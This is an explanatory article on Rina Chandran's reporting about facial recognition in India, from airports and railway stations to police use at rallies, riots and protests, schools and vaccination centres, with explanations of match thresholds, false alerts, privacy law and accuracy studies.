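# Rina Chandran's reporting on facial recognition and police surveillance in India

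## The reporter, the technology and the law in 2019

Rina Chandran is a journalist who covered technology and rights in Asia for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of Thomson Reuters. Between 2019 and 2023 she wrote a series of articles on the spread of facial recognition in India. Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into numbers and measures how similar it is to stored faces. *The Landscape of Facial Recognition Technologies in India* (Sinha, 2024) described an exponential rise in its use over the previous five years, in policing, healthcare, schools and even cafes. For most of that time India had no general data protection law. Chandran's articles, most well under a thousand words, recorded what officials planned, how they defended it and what lawyers and campaigners feared would follow.

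Chandran worked for more than a dozen years as a business journalist in India, Singapore and New York, with Reuters, Bloomberg and the Financial Times, before joining the Foundation's team in India in January 2016, according to her Bangkok Post biography. She was then in Mumbai, writing about land and property rights, according to a World Economic Forum profile from that period, *Rina Chandran*. In 2019 she still wrote mostly about cities and land. Her Japan Times author page, *Rina Chandran*, lists her first facial recognition story between a piece on Japan's emptying villages and one on artificial islands off Hong Kong.

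She later became the Foundation's Asia tech correspondent, based in Bangkok. Rest of World, a publication that covers technology outside the West, hired her as Southeast Asia editor in 2024. She became a deputy editor there on 1 January 2025, in charge of China and Latin America coverage.

### The articles

Seven of the stories below can be firmly attributed to Chandran. The other four are Foundation stories whose surviving copies don't carry her byline, so they are credited here only to the Foundation.

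- 29 July 2019, signed: The Japan Times' *Facial recognition push at India airports raises privacy concerns* (2019) covered a launch at Bengaluru airport and a test at Hyderabad.
- 7 November 2019, unsigned: The Express Tribune's *Mass surveillance fears as India readies facial recognition system* (2019) dealt with the national system, the nationwide police project for which India's National Crime Records Bureau had sought bids.
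- 25 November 2019, unsigned: The Express Tribune's *Facial recognition at Indian cafe chain sparks calls for data protection law* (2019) followed complaints from customers of the Chaayos chain.
- 30 December 2019, signed: Chandran (2019), in *Privacy fears as Indian police use facial recognition at Modi rally*, reported that Delhi Police had screened the crowd at a political rally.
- January 2020, unsigned: the Foundation covered face checks on voters in the southern state of Telangana. The newspaper Eastern Eye reported the same plan under another byline, that of Radhakrishna.
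- 28 January 2020, unsigned: The Fiji Times ran the Foundation's story on cameras at railway stations.
- 22 January 2021, signed: Chandran (2021), in *Privacy fears as Indian city readies facial recognition to spot harassed women*, examined a police plan in Lucknow.
- 2 March 2021, signed: Chandran (2021), in *Fears for children's privacy as Delhi schools install facial recognition*, found the software in at least a dozen government-funded schools.
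- 15 April 2021, signed: Chandran (2021), in *Fears of vaccine exclusion as India uses digital ID, facial recognition*, looked at face checks at vaccination centres.
- January 2022, signed: Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court* reported a lawsuit against the Telangana authorities.
- September 2023, signed: Context's *Racist, sexist, casteist* widened the subject to caste, religion and artificial intelligence.

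The bylines have gaps partly because the Foundation ran something close to a wire service, and newspapers picked up its reports through Reuters. The Independent printed the Delhi rally story under Chandran's name with "Reuters" at the foot. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani daily, credited the November 2019 story on the national system to Reuters alone and said its main source had spoken to Reuters. That unsigned story and the rally story share a sentence, nearly word for word, about uses running "from tracking criminals to catching truant students". The overlap suggests that one person may have written both, but agencies also reuse background paragraphs in different reporters' stories. Datelines are no more reliable for identifying the writer, since the cafe story was datelined Bangkok, where Chandran worked, and the railways story New Delhi.

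The Foundation's own copies might have resolved this. Its news operation began in 1997 as AlertNet, a humanitarian service, and employed around 45 journalists at its height, according to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters Foundation to close its news operation* (2026). In 2022 the Foundation replaced its old site with Context. Its former chief executive Monique Villa wrote in The Baron's *Sad to see TRF news disappear at a time of global need* that much of the earlier archive disappeared in the move. Context has since stopped publishing new reporting too, though its site stays online as an archive. Villa's successor, Antonio Zappulla, blamed the closure on shrinking donor support and overlap with Reuters, according to JournalismPakistan's *Thomson Reuters Foundation to close Context news brand* (2026).

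Chandran mostly reported on India from another country, which affected whom she quoted. She tends to quote officials secondhand. The police commissioners of Lucknow and Hyderabad were speaking to reporters generally, the head of the National Health Authority was speaking to an online publication, and the fuller police account of the Delhi rally came from a newspaper. The ministry or city government she approached often did not reply. Campaigners spoke to her directly, and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a Delhi digital rights organisation, did so repeatedly. Its lawyer Anushka Jain appears in all four signed articles from January 2021 to January 2022, the last about a lawsuit that the group had helped to prepare. The articles are therefore a good record of public plans and the objections to them, but they contain much less about how any given system performed, which officials weren't disclosing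 and campaigners mostly couldn't know.

### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software finds the face in a camera image or uploaded photograph and usually turns and rescales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network trained on a very large number of labelled photographs then converts the face into a template, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training pushes the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The individual numbers needn't correspond to anything a person would notice, such as the width of a nose.

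The software then compares templates. A common measure of the similarity between two lists *x* and *y* is the cosine of the angle between them, *x·y* / (|*x*||*y*|), which reaches 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. Many products rescale this similarity score to a percentage. Somebody has to choose the match threshold, the score above which the system or its operator treats two images as the same person. In a well-run system, a person then looks at both images, and ideally at other evidence, before anyone acts.

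The numbers that facial recognition software computes from a face vary with the image. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, lists photograph quality, lighting, makeup, distance, camera angle, pose and expression among the factors that affect accuracy. Two pictures of the same woman, one taken in an office and the other in a crowded street, may get a lower similarity score than pictures of two strangers taken in good light.

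The score is generally not the probability that a match is correct, though people often misread it as one. The Centre describes it as the likelihood that the two images show the same individual. The Indian Express (2022) reported that Delhi Police counted a match as positive at "an accuracy rate of 80 per cent", citing records that the Internet Freedom Foundation had obtained through formal requests for government records under the Right to Information Act of 2005. A score of 80 means that two templates lie a certain distance apart on that product's scale. How often such a pair shows the same person depends on the software, the images and, above all, how many people the system is searching through.

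That last factor separates two uses of the same software. Verification compares a face with one stored image to confirm a claimed identity, as at an airport gate. Identification compares a face with many stored images to find out who a person is, as police do with a watchlist. Chandran's Telangana story uses "verification" for checking a live image against a whole database, which is identification. The difference matters because the two uses typically cause different harms. In verification, the common worry is a missed match, where the system fails to recognise the right person and that person loses a service. Telangana's election commission allowed for this in its polling station trial, where, Radhakrishna reported, no one was to be denied the vote because of a negative result. In identification, the greater worry is a false match, where the system mistakes one person for another, because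 the wrong person may then have to explain themselves to the police.

No threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed matches. Raising it reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more of the people it is meant to find, and lowering it does the reverse. Better software and better images improve this trade-off, but the operator still has to choose a threshold.

According to the Foundation's railways story, a trial at Bengaluru station involved about 500,000 faces a day. If, for illustration, 50 of those faces belonged to wanted people, and the system caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would produce 45 correct alerts and about 500 false ones (0.1% of 499,950). About 8% of the roughly 545 alerts would be correct.

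The 90% applies to 50 people and the 0.1% to almost half a million, which is a problem even though both rates sound respectable. The table keeps the same crowd and changes the threshold, again with assumed error rates.

| Threshold | Wanted people caught | Wanted people missed | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 98%, flags 1% of others) | 49 | 1 | about 5,000 | about 1% |
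| Middle (catches 90%, flags 0.1%) | 45 | 5 | about 500 | about 8% |
| High (catches 70%, flags 0.01%) | 35 | 15 | about 50 | about 41% |

A system with an 8% hit rate can still be useful. It has cut half a million faces to 545, and an officer who treats an alert only as a reason to look again may do little harm with it. But 545 alerts a day is about one every two and a half minutes around the clock, which leaves little time for looking again. The errors also won't fall evenly. The half a million scans include repeat scans of commuters, and a man who resembles someone on the list could set off the same alert every morning.

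A larger stored database also produces more false alerts. If a watchlist has 1,000 faces, and each comparison with a stranger has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a passer-by's chance of a false alert is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000, or about 0.1%, the rate used above. With 100,000 faces and the same threshold, the chance rises to about 9.5%, which at Bengaluru would mean more than 47,000 false alerts a day. To avoid this, the operator would have to raise the threshold sharply and accept missing more people who are on the list.

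This is partly why the scope of the national system mattered so much in 2019. Smriti Parsheera, writing in The Leap Blog (2020), noted that the tender's list of databases ended with "any other image database available with police / other entity". The crime records bureau later suggested a somewhat narrower scope in reply to a legal notice from the Internet Freedom Foundation. Parsheera thought that a system designed this way would expand, whatever the bureau initially intended.

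### The law in 2019

Indian law offered little protection against this surveillance beyond a constitutional right to privacy. In August 2017 nine judges of the Supreme Court held unanimously, in Puttaswamy v. Union of India, that privacy is a fundamental right. The case grew out of a challenge to Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity number, which is linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and face. In her rally story, Chandran calls it a ruling "on" Aadhaar, which slightly simplifies what happened. The 2017 judgment settled whether the right existed, and a smaller bench ruled on Aadhaar itself a year later.

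The right is not absolute. The state may intrude on privacy if it passes certain tests, and JURIST's *India court directs government to reply to policing and facial recognition technology* (2022) gives the version that the Telangana petitioner later relied on:

1. Legality: a law must authorise the intrusion.
2. Legitimate aim: the state must be pursuing a proper public purpose.
3. Proportionality: the intrusion must serve that purpose and go no further than it requires.
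4. Procedural safeguards: there must be protections against abuse.

Other writers list the tests differently. Vidushi Marda, a lawyer at the human rights group Article 19 whom the Foundation's stories also quote, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2020) that an intrusion must be necessary and proportionate, pursue a legitimate aim and be rationally connected to it. The lists vary because several judges wrote separate opinions in the case. The first three tests in the list above come from the lead opinion, and the requirement of safeguards comes from a concurring opinion by Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul.

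Marda also noted that the Supreme Court had said privacy extends to public spaces, so a person doesn't give it up by walking into a station. Marda also cited a 2019 Bombay High Court ruling that the state has to show that the particular measure is proportionate and cannot simply invoke law and order or security.

The official defence of facial recognition addressed only some of these tests. Authorities repeatedly said that India had too few police and that the software would catch criminals and find missing children. The Express Tribune's story on the national system cited a United Nations figure of 144 officers for every 100,000 citizens. These arguments supported the legitimate aim, which hardly anyone disputed, and some of them bore on proportionality, but none identified a law authorising the technology. When the Internet Freedom Foundation asked for the legal basis of the national system,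 the home ministry pointed to a 2009 Cabinet note. Marda replied that such a note is a procedural document, not a law, and concluded that police use of facial recognition had no legal basis.

Her argument on the first test is hard to rebut. The nearest statute, the Identification of Prisoners Act of 1920, let police photograph convicts and some arrested people, which is different from scanning a crowd of passers-by. Proportionality was a more open question in 2019, because it depends on facts such as error rates, how long images are stored and who sees them, and the authorities had published very little about these.

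A data protection statute would have dealt with many of those facts in advance. Such laws usually limit how organisations use personal data and how long they keep it, and set up a regulator to hear complaints. A constitutional right works more slowly, because someone has to learn that a camera has scanned her, find a lawyer and go to court. Apar Gupta, executive director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, told Thomson Reuters Foundation reporters in November and December 2019 that the 2017 privacy ruling had not curbed the rollout.

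The government accepted that a statute was missing. Scroll.in reported that the minister Ravi Shankar Prasad promised to draft one in July 2019, as the upper house of Parliament passed amendments to the Aadhaar law. A Personal Data Protection Bill reached Parliament that December. Critics immediately objected to the powers it gave the state. The Foundation's accounts of those powers differ. Chandran's rally story says the government could ask companies for anonymised personal data and other non-personal data, to deliver services and make policy. The unsigned railways story, published a month later, says it could ask them for "users' data", which sounds more alarming. The bill never became law, and India had no data protection Act until 2023.

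## Airports, railways and the Delhi rally, 2019 to 2020

### Airports

In the last week of July 2019, while the government was still promising a data protection law, Bengaluru airport began to identify passengers by their faces. The slogan was "your face is your boarding pass", and passengers no longer had to show a boarding pass or passport. Hyderabad airport was also testing facial recognition that month. The Japan Times ran the story under Chandran's name. Eastern Eye ran a story with the same opening paragraphs under Radhakrishna's name, so the Radhakrishna byline on Eastern Eye's Telangana voting story is also weak evidence of who wrote it.

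Vidushi Marda of Article 19 said on 25 July that because India had no data protection law, anyone who deployed facial recognition had "carte blanche to do whatever they want with your most intimate data". She also called the technology "famously inaccurate and completely unreliable". That is an overstatement for verification at an airport gate, where passengers usually cooperate and stand still in decent light.

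An airport spokeswoman replied that the airport used the data only to authenticate passengers and deleted it within a few hours of the flight. That may well have been true, but India had no data protection regulator to check it. The government's travel policy required consent before anyone used the data for marketing and gave passengers a right to opt out. Marda doubted this would help much, since people tend to choose convenience when they see no tangible downside.

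The civil aviation ministry had launched the national scheme, Digi Yatra, in June 2017. By early 2024 it was running at Delhi, Bengaluru, Mumbai, Cochin and Hyderabad, among other airports. Writing in The India Forum's *Digi Yatra* (2024), Disha Verma of the Internet Freedom Foundation found that official sources differed on how long airports keep the data. In April 2023 the ministry said airports purge it within 24 hours of departure. Under the scheme's own policy, the airport operator keeps travel data, including the passenger's Digi Yatra credential, for 30 days. Both periods are longer than the few hours Bengaluru airport had promised.

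Many passengers at Delhi airport didn't know they were trading privacy for convenience, a choice Marda had expected them to make. Verma cited a LocalCircles survey of 21,000 domestic passengers there, in which 29% had signed up without realising it and only 15% had used the service knowing what it offered. Passengers also complained that staff had pressed or misled them into scanning their faces. The aviation minister and the head of the Digi Yatra Foundation, which runs the scheme, acknowledged the problem and promised to train staff. The foundation is a private company in which public bodies hold 26%, and the Right to Information Act doesn't cover it, so passengers can't demand its records, including any that would show which retention period airports actually follow.

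### The national system

In early November 2019 the National Crime Records Bureau was about to award the contract for the national system. The bureau described the project as a way to modernise the police, gather information and identify criminals, and the plan also included finding missing children. In the story The Express Tribune ran, Apar Gupta complained that the authorities had disclosed little about where they would use the system, what they would do with the data or how they would regulate its storage. He objected to gathering data in public places "without there being an underlying cause to do so".

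Marda was more worried about who would bear the errors. She argued that the software makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women, ethnic minorities and transgender people, and that using it in a justice system where minorities and indigenous people are already over-represented would give the results "a veneer of technological objectivity".

The home ministry did not return calls. Officials generally pointed to the shortage of police. Delhi Police said that a trial in 2018 had identified nearly 3,000 missing children in a matter of days. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Delhi High Court's remarks in January 2019, when the judges said the software had not helped to solve a single missing-child case and called this "most unacceptable", according to the Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), an investigation with the Indian news site The Wire.

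Both statements could be true. The police had connected the software to a register of missing and found children, so an "identification" may have meant only that two photographs in the register looked alike. If so, the 3,000 figure counted possible matches rather than children reunited with their families.

It is unclear whether the bureau ever built the national system. Srinivas Kodali, a transparency campaigner, told The Wire that state police forces had set up their own facial recognition systems before the government proposed a national one to link them. By 2025, police in several states, including Punjab, Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan and Telangana, had their own AI tools. Much of what Gupta and Marda feared therefore did not depend on the central contract.

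Later in November 2019, customers of the café chain Chaayos complained that cameras had captured their faces without consent, explanation or any way to opt out. The Internet Freedom Foundation called for a moratorium until India had a data protection law. Chaayos said in a statement carried by The Express Tribune that it was testing facial recognition in selected cafés to shorten purchase times. It said that it encrypted the data and would not share it, and that customers could opt out.

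### The rally of 22 December 2019

On 30 December 2019 a police spokesman confirmed that officers had used facial recognition to screen the crowd at Prime Minister Narendra Modi's rally in Delhi on 22 December, but gave no further details. Technology analysts whom Chandran cited said this was the first time it had been done at an Indian political rally. The rally took place amid nationwide protests against a new citizenship law, which offered faster citizenship to refugees from several religious minorities in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Afghanistan, but not to Muslims. At least 25 people had died in the protests by the end of the month.

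The software was the system the Delhi Police had acquired after the High Court directed them, in March 2018, to use such technology to trace missing children. The Indian Express described its use at the rally, and the Pulitzer Center investigation later retold that account. A camera filmed each person at the metal detector gate and sent the pictures to a control room at the venue. The software compared each face with a stored set within five seconds. Some of the stored faces came from police footage of earlier protests. The police were looking for "habitual protesters" and "rowdy elements", and wanted to keep out anyone who might shout slogans or raise banners.

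The police had three sets of faces at the time, according to The News Minute's *Explained*. One covered more than 150,000 "history-sheeters", people with a police record of past offences, and another covered 2,000 terror suspects. The third covered "rabble-rousers and miscreants", a category with no formal definition.

Gupta called the screening "illegal and unconstitutional" and "an act of mass surveillance". He said the police had impaired the rights to assembly, speech and political participation by building a database from public protests and running it on people attending a rally. The police replied, through The Indian Express, that they had acted on credible intelligence about possible disruptions and had checks against misuse of the data. Their spokesman said, "Racial or religious profiling is never a relevant parameter while building these datasets."

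The police replied that they did not select faces by race or religion, which doesn't answer Gupta's complaint that they were collecting the faces of protesters. Collecting protesters' faces was also hard to separate from selecting by religion that December, because many of the people protesting against a law that left out Muslims were probably Muslim.

Gupta had a good case on legality. In reply to right to information requests, the police later admitted that they had sought no legal opinion before buying the software and that no specific rule governed its use. In February 2020 they told the Internet Freedom Foundation that they might also use it in investigations, for public safety and security, which went well beyond the court's order about missing children. Some protesters had begun to take precautions. The Hans India's *Use of facial recognition tech during protests causes stir* quoted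 Taneja, 28, who created a popular online cartoon about cheap ways to hide one's face and said she did not know what the authorities would do with her data. The police called such worries unwarranted.

### The arrests after the 2020 riots

On 24 February 2020, communal violence broke out in north-east Delhi, and the police used facial recognition to find suspects. In March, Amit Shah, the home minister, told the upper house of Parliament that the software had identified 1,922 perpetrators. In reply to a 2022 information request, the police said they had used it in more than 750 of the 758 riot cases.

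The Wire concluded from these numbers that the software had helped to "solve" almost 99% of the cases and had identified at least 73% of the 2,619 people arrested. The numbers don't establish either conclusion, because software can play a minor part in a case and Shah's 1,922 may include people the police never arrested. The Wire also cited press reports that more than 80% of the cases heard so far had ended in acquittal or discharge. That suggests the evidence was often poor, though a prosecution can fail for reasons unrelated to a face match.

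In the case of Head Constable Ratan Lal's murder, the investigating officer told The Wire that police had identified all 29 accused using image enhancement and facial recognition software. The lawyer for Ali, The Wire's name for one of the accused, said officers collected CCTV footage from alleys near the scene and picked frames that showed a suspect's face from the front or side. The lawyer said they then used the software to match those frames with people in three short videos supplied by onlookers, the longest under two minutes.

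Ali's lawyer said the man throwing stones in one video stood far back, in profile, and wore a black shirt and a white jacket, while the CCTV showed Ali in a different coloured shirt and no jacket. Another accused man, whom The Wire calls Mohammed, said the person police identified as him was at least five inches taller and had different hair and shoes. Judges who granted bail in several of the cases left the authenticity of the footage and the validity of its analysis for trial. Ali spent more than four and a half years in jail before he got bail, and Mohammed spent about two. By mid-2025, 27 of the 29 had bail and a court had discharged one more.

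An identification parade, in which a witness has to pick the suspect out of a group of similar-looking people, might have caught a bad match. The Wire reviewed court documents for at least 50 accused people and found no parade for any of them. It contrasted this with a police manual's warning against delaying parades, although the manual dates from 2024, four years after the arrests. Under the manual, officers investigating a riot should also run CCTV photographs through facial recognition to gather leads, which sensibly limits what a match can prove. Officers may not know enough to observe that limit, since only one of the 2,620 teaching periods in the syllabus for new sub-inspectors covers facial recognition.

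The Wire's central claim, that police arrested Ali and Mohammed on software matches alone, rests heavily on what defence lawyers said and on the lack of public witnesses. The police did not answer The Wire's questions. Several lawyers told The Wire that police have no legal duty to tell an accused person that software identified him. If they are right, some defendants won't know there is a match to challenge.

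### Jantar Mantar, 2026

Delhi Police later used the software to investigate the 2021 farmers' protests and the 2022 Jahangirpuri riots, and the camera network kept growing. The Internet Freedom Foundation estimated in The News Minute that it had about 25,000 cameras by 2026, and police said that February that 2,100 AI-enabled cameras were working. Official and press accounts of the database's size vary widely. In 2025 a senior officer spoke of more than 20,000 known criminals, while reports around Independence Day put it at about 300,000 records. If the threshold stayed the same, the larger list would produce up to about 15 times as many false alerts.

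In 2025 the home ministry cited a Delhi Police order of 9 June 2022 as the legal basis. The order let officers use the software to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals". Marda had argued about the national system that a Cabinet note is not a law. By that reasoning, an order that a police force issues to itself is surely not a law either.

On 20 June 2026, a group calling itself the Cockroach Janta Party began a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, over a leaked paper for NEET, the national medical entrance exam. A march on 20 July ended in clashes that injured nearly 70 students, according to official figures, and about 200 security personnel, according to police. Police said facial recognition cameras and surveillance vans had helped them identify more than 2,500 people with criminal backgrounds and keep out "anti-social elements", according to Deccan Chronicle's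 *Facial Tech At Protest Sparks Privacy Row*. The number also appears in the OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500 at Jantar Mantar* (2026), an automatically generated entry in its monitor of AI incidents, dated 23 July.

Aishe Ghosh, a former president of the Jawaharlal Nehru University students' union, had by then taken the police to the Delhi High Court. Her petition was mostly about ordinary filming. According to Bar and Bench's *PIL filed before Delhi High Court against police surveillance of CJP protest*, she alleged that officers photographed protesters constantly, even while they ate and rested, and threatened to send students' pictures to their parents and colleges. She asked the court to suspend the surveillance, make the police disclose the legal basis for it and their rules for keeping data, and order guidelines for policing peaceful assemblies.

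Srivastava reported in *Ensuring law and order, not snooping* that the police denied any intrusive surveillance at a hearing on 20 July. Tushar Mehta, the solicitor general, said that officers routinely recorded protests at the site and that the protesters filmed one another anyway. He called the case "luxury litigation". The Delhi High Court asked whether any standard procedure existed for policing such protests. Its order of 24 July, *Ms Aishe Ghosh versus Union of India & Anr* (2026), recorded that the arguments were inconclusive and set the next hearing for 27 July.

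By then the organisers had called off the protest, on 25 July, after the education minister resigned, and the government argued that the petition no longer served any purpose. The judges told Ghosh to "let things cool down further" and file a petition that was not about one protest, according to ThePrint's *PIL over surveillance at Jantar Mantar protest infructuous, Centre tells Delhi HC* (2026). Her lawyer replied that some requests still needed a decision, including one for the police to destroy the personal data they had collected. At the latest reported stage, on 28 July, the court orally suggested a fresh petition after examining police procedures and the data protection Act, according to Prasad's *Jantar Mantar Protests* (2026). A general case might well produce better rules, but it would not quickly resolve what happens to the pictures the police already had.

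A. A. Rahim, a member of the upper house from Kerala, filed a petition through the same lawyer as Ghosh. Rahim (2026), in *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, challenged the facial recognition itself. He asked the Supreme Court to bar indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful assemblies until Parliament passed a law to authorise and regulate it, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026). On 13 August the judges agreed to hear him alongside earlier petitions and issued notice to the government and the police commissioner, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026).

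Five days later the police gave the court a fuller account. According to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, they counted 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July, 92 of whom (about 3%) had links to more than ten cases each. The police also said that the system holds details of people accused of serious offences, so a "criminal record" here may not mean a conviction. The riot cases show that an accusation may not lead to one.

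According to the police affidavit, the system does not "capture, create, generate or maintain profiles of every individual" at the site. The police may not store such profiles, but the claim can't be true of what the cameras do, because the software had to check every face it picked up to tell whether it was on the list, even if the police discarded the results at once. The police told the court that they hold the listed people's biometrics in line with statute. Rahim complained that no statute lets them scan everybody else to find those people.

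### Railway stations and trains

In January 2020 a senior railways official, who would not be named, told the Foundation that most major stations would have facial recognition by the end of the year. "The railways will become like a virtual fortress," he said in the story carried by NDTV. The Bengaluru trial was already matching passengers' faces against a police database of criminals. He said the railways would store images remotely for up to 30 days, and that the Railway Protection Force, which handles security, could see them with approval from "authorised persons", whom he did not identify.

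Raman Jit Singh Chima, Asia policy director at the digital rights group Access Now, called the plan "dangerous". He wanted to know who could see passengers' data, which outside companies were involved and how anyone could tell that the railways were not leaking the data or using it for something else. The official said "there is no other alternative" because human policing could do only so much in a country of India's size. The railways carry about 23 million people a day, and traffickers use them to move women and children. Those are serious reasons to want better security, but they leave Chima's questions about the data unanswered.

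The Internet Freedom Foundation put similar questions to RailTel, the railways' telecoms company, in February 2020. *Ministry of Railways*, from the foundation's tracking project Panoptic, records that RailTel handed over the tender, which covered 983 stations, but refused to say anything substantial about the legal basis, the databases or who could operate the software. It also notes that the railways could keep "important videos" for longer than 30 days. One outside company became known in 2021, when the Russian firm NtechLab won a contract for 30 stations in Gujarat and Maharashtra.

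The railways missed their deadline by a wide margin. In July 2022 the system was working at 269 stations, according to Biometric Update's *India’s RailTel plans facial recognition deployment at over 6K stations*. RailTel was then aiming for 756 by January 2023 and eventually 6,049.

The plans for trains grew even faster. In early 2020 the railways had surveillance cameras in 1,200 of 58,000 carriages. A tender of February 2024 sought them for 44,038, with at least four in each carriage, according to Biometric Update's *Indian Railways coaches to get 175K facial recognition cameras*. The railways wanted the software to check every face, including children's, against criminal databases, with 99% accuracy for people without masks. It also had to handle at least 100 new faces an hour in each carriage, or about 4.4 million an hour across all 44,038. If the 1% of errors were all false matches,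 the Railway Protection Force would face some 44,000 false alerts an hour. The real number would depend on the software's match threshold and on how many cameras the railways install. Their record at stations suggests they will install fewer than planned, and later.

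## Schools, street cameras and vaccination, 2021: accuracy and bias

By early 2021, Indian officials wanted to use facial recognition for more than finding suspects. Between January and April, Chandran reported on plans to use it to protect women in Lucknow, watch over pupils in Delhi and check the identity of people arriving for Covid-19 vaccines in Jharkhand. Anushka Jain of the Internet Freedom Foundation objected to all three. In the schools and vaccination stories, Jain relied heavily on the claim that the technology is inaccurate. That claim is harder to assess than either side suggested.

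### Lucknow's distress cameras

Lucknow's police had identified about 200 places that women often visited and where they reported the most harassment. The police commissioner, D.K. Thakur, said the force would set up five cameras that could alert the nearest police station. The cameras would become active "as soon as the expressions of a woman in distress change". Chandran reported that he didn't say which expressions would count. According to The Wire, Prashant Kumar, a senior state police officer, described the idea in much the same way to an audience in Lucknow.

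Jain called the plan "absurd". She asked whether police would turn up if she got angry while talking to her mother on the phone, and said that increasing patrols would be more feasible. Roop Rekha Verma, a women's rights activist in the city, said police often turned away women who came to complain, and doubted that they would act on a facial expression. Marda expected the cameras to become "a new form of exercising power over women".

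Good results in identity tests don't support the Lucknow plan, because reading distress from a face is a different task, and the case for it is much weaker. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), who works on face software tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates recognition, which identifies who is in an image, from analysis, which determines something else about the image. Whether two photographs show the same woman has a definite answer, so a tester with labelled pictures can count the mistakes. A distress camera has to infer a feeling from a facial movement, and then a threat in the street from the feeling. People scowl when nothing is wrong, and a frightened woman may keep her face blank to avoid provoking the man who is following her. Even a correct reading of distress wouldn't reveal its cause, as Analytics India Magazine pointed out.

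By 2025 the city had a different system, with about 1,061 cameras at 221 locations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Watched but Unprotected* (2025), another investigation with The Wire. About 700 ran software meant to detect actions such as hand-waving, fighting and stalking, and 100 of those also had facial recognition. The examples don't include facial expressions, so the police may have dropped the original idea.

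The control room received 5,000 to 6,000 alerts a day, and staff said only about 10% were valid. Until September 2025 it was open from 8 am to 8 pm, with 10 to 15 operators on a shift. To review every alert in those hours, each operator would have had to judge one every minute or two. A technician said that facial recognition in particular was "not functioning effectively".

In March 2025 a 32-year-old woman took an autorickshaw from a Lucknow bus terminal at about 1.30 am, and the driver and his brother allegedly raped and murdered her. An investigating officer said the 163 cameras along the route had produced no real-time alert that could have helped, and the control room was closed at that hour. The woman's brother said he had called the emergency number repeatedly, but police began checking footage only after he reached the station. Verma's objection in 2021 had been about this kind of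 police response.

Marda's fear also had some basis. The list of 45 situations that could trigger an alert included "road blockages" and "crowd formation", which would cover most protests. The list alone doesn't prove that police have used a women's safety system against protesters.

### Pupils in Delhi

Delhi's city government decided in 2019 to install CCTV cameras in more than 700 public schools. In December 2020 the Internet Freedom Foundation asked the education department whether any of them used facial recognition. According to the foundation's *The Delhi Govt. is using facial recognition on children in Govt. schools*, the department passed the request to the schools without answering it, and more than 100 replied. Some confirmed that they used it, and some replies cited security and surveillance. Others said the question was for the department. The "at least a dozen" schools in Chandran's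 story are therefore a minimum.

Jain called the software an "overreach" and worried that it could point to the wrong child after a crime. Prasanth Sugathan, legal director of the Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital rights group, said that such systems often came without a privacy policy or guardians' consent. He was concerned about leaks and about the effect of "always-on surveillance" on children.

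The Delhi authorities did not respond to Chandran. They had said earlier that CCTV reduced truancy, and the chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, had called it "extremely important" for safety. In these statements, they defended cameras but did not explain why a school needed software to identify the children in the pictures, when teachers generally know their pupils.

The Internet Freedom Foundation asked Delhi's child rights commission to recommend an immediate ban. It is unclear whether the commission acted or how many schools still use the software. Karnataka later also planned to use facial recognition for school attendance, according to the OECD's *Karnataka Faces Backlash Over Planned AI Facial Recognition in Schools*.

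### Vaccination in Jharkhand

In April 2021, as India recorded more than 200,000 Covid-19 cases in a day, officials in Jharkhand were testing face checks linked to Aadhaar. R.S. Sharma, head of the National Health Authority, said the checks could soon replace fingerprint and iris machines at vaccination centres across the country to avoid infections. The aim was sensible, since people touch fingerprint scanners. Sharma later said the system would not be mandatory, though new guidelines made Aadhaar the "preferred" way to verify identity.

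Jain was worried about Aadhaar itself, which more than 100 million people lacked, according to a 2019 study that Chandran cited. Jain also worried that the software might fail to recognise people who did have a number, particularly as their faces might have changed in the decade since Aadhaar began. The health ministry did not reply to Chandran.

The ministry answered a right to information request in June 2021. Basu and Jain report in *Government endorses the use of facial recognition for "touchless" vaccination process* that the ministry confirmed the face checks and said the pilot was continuing. It said that images went to the Aadhaar authority for verification and that it kept no separate database of them. It could not supply a privacy impact assessment, any information about accuracy or a legal order authorising the checks.

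The ministry had also told Parliament that people could register with other forms of identification. If staff at the centres accepted these, a failed face check would have delayed someone's vaccination by a few minutes but not prevented it. Without a count of people turned away, it is hard to know how often staff accepted them.

Jain's point about ageing is weaker now than it was in 2021, at least for adults. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people and searched it with ten current algorithms. Photographs of him from as late as 2021 brought up the right entry as the top result. However, he tested only his own face, and he still lists long-term ageing among the remaining causes of error. He also lists children, which supports what Jain said about schools.

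### What the accuracy figures measured

The claim that facial recognition fails on darker-skinned women comes largely from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study led by Joy Buolamwini. It tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They were wrong for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Ayushman Kaul and Divij Joshi repeated those figures in DFRLab's *The global AI industry is intensifying mass surveillance in India*, but described the second as an error rate in "identifying" dark-skinned women. Classifying gender is what Grother calls analysis, and a program can get a woman's gender wrong and still match two pictures of her correctly.

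The study prompted better-targeted work. NIST began testing identity matching for differences between groups at the end of 2019, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST found that most algorithms it tested performed differently for different groups. The concern was therefore justified for recognition too, but the 34.7% figure doesn't apply to it.

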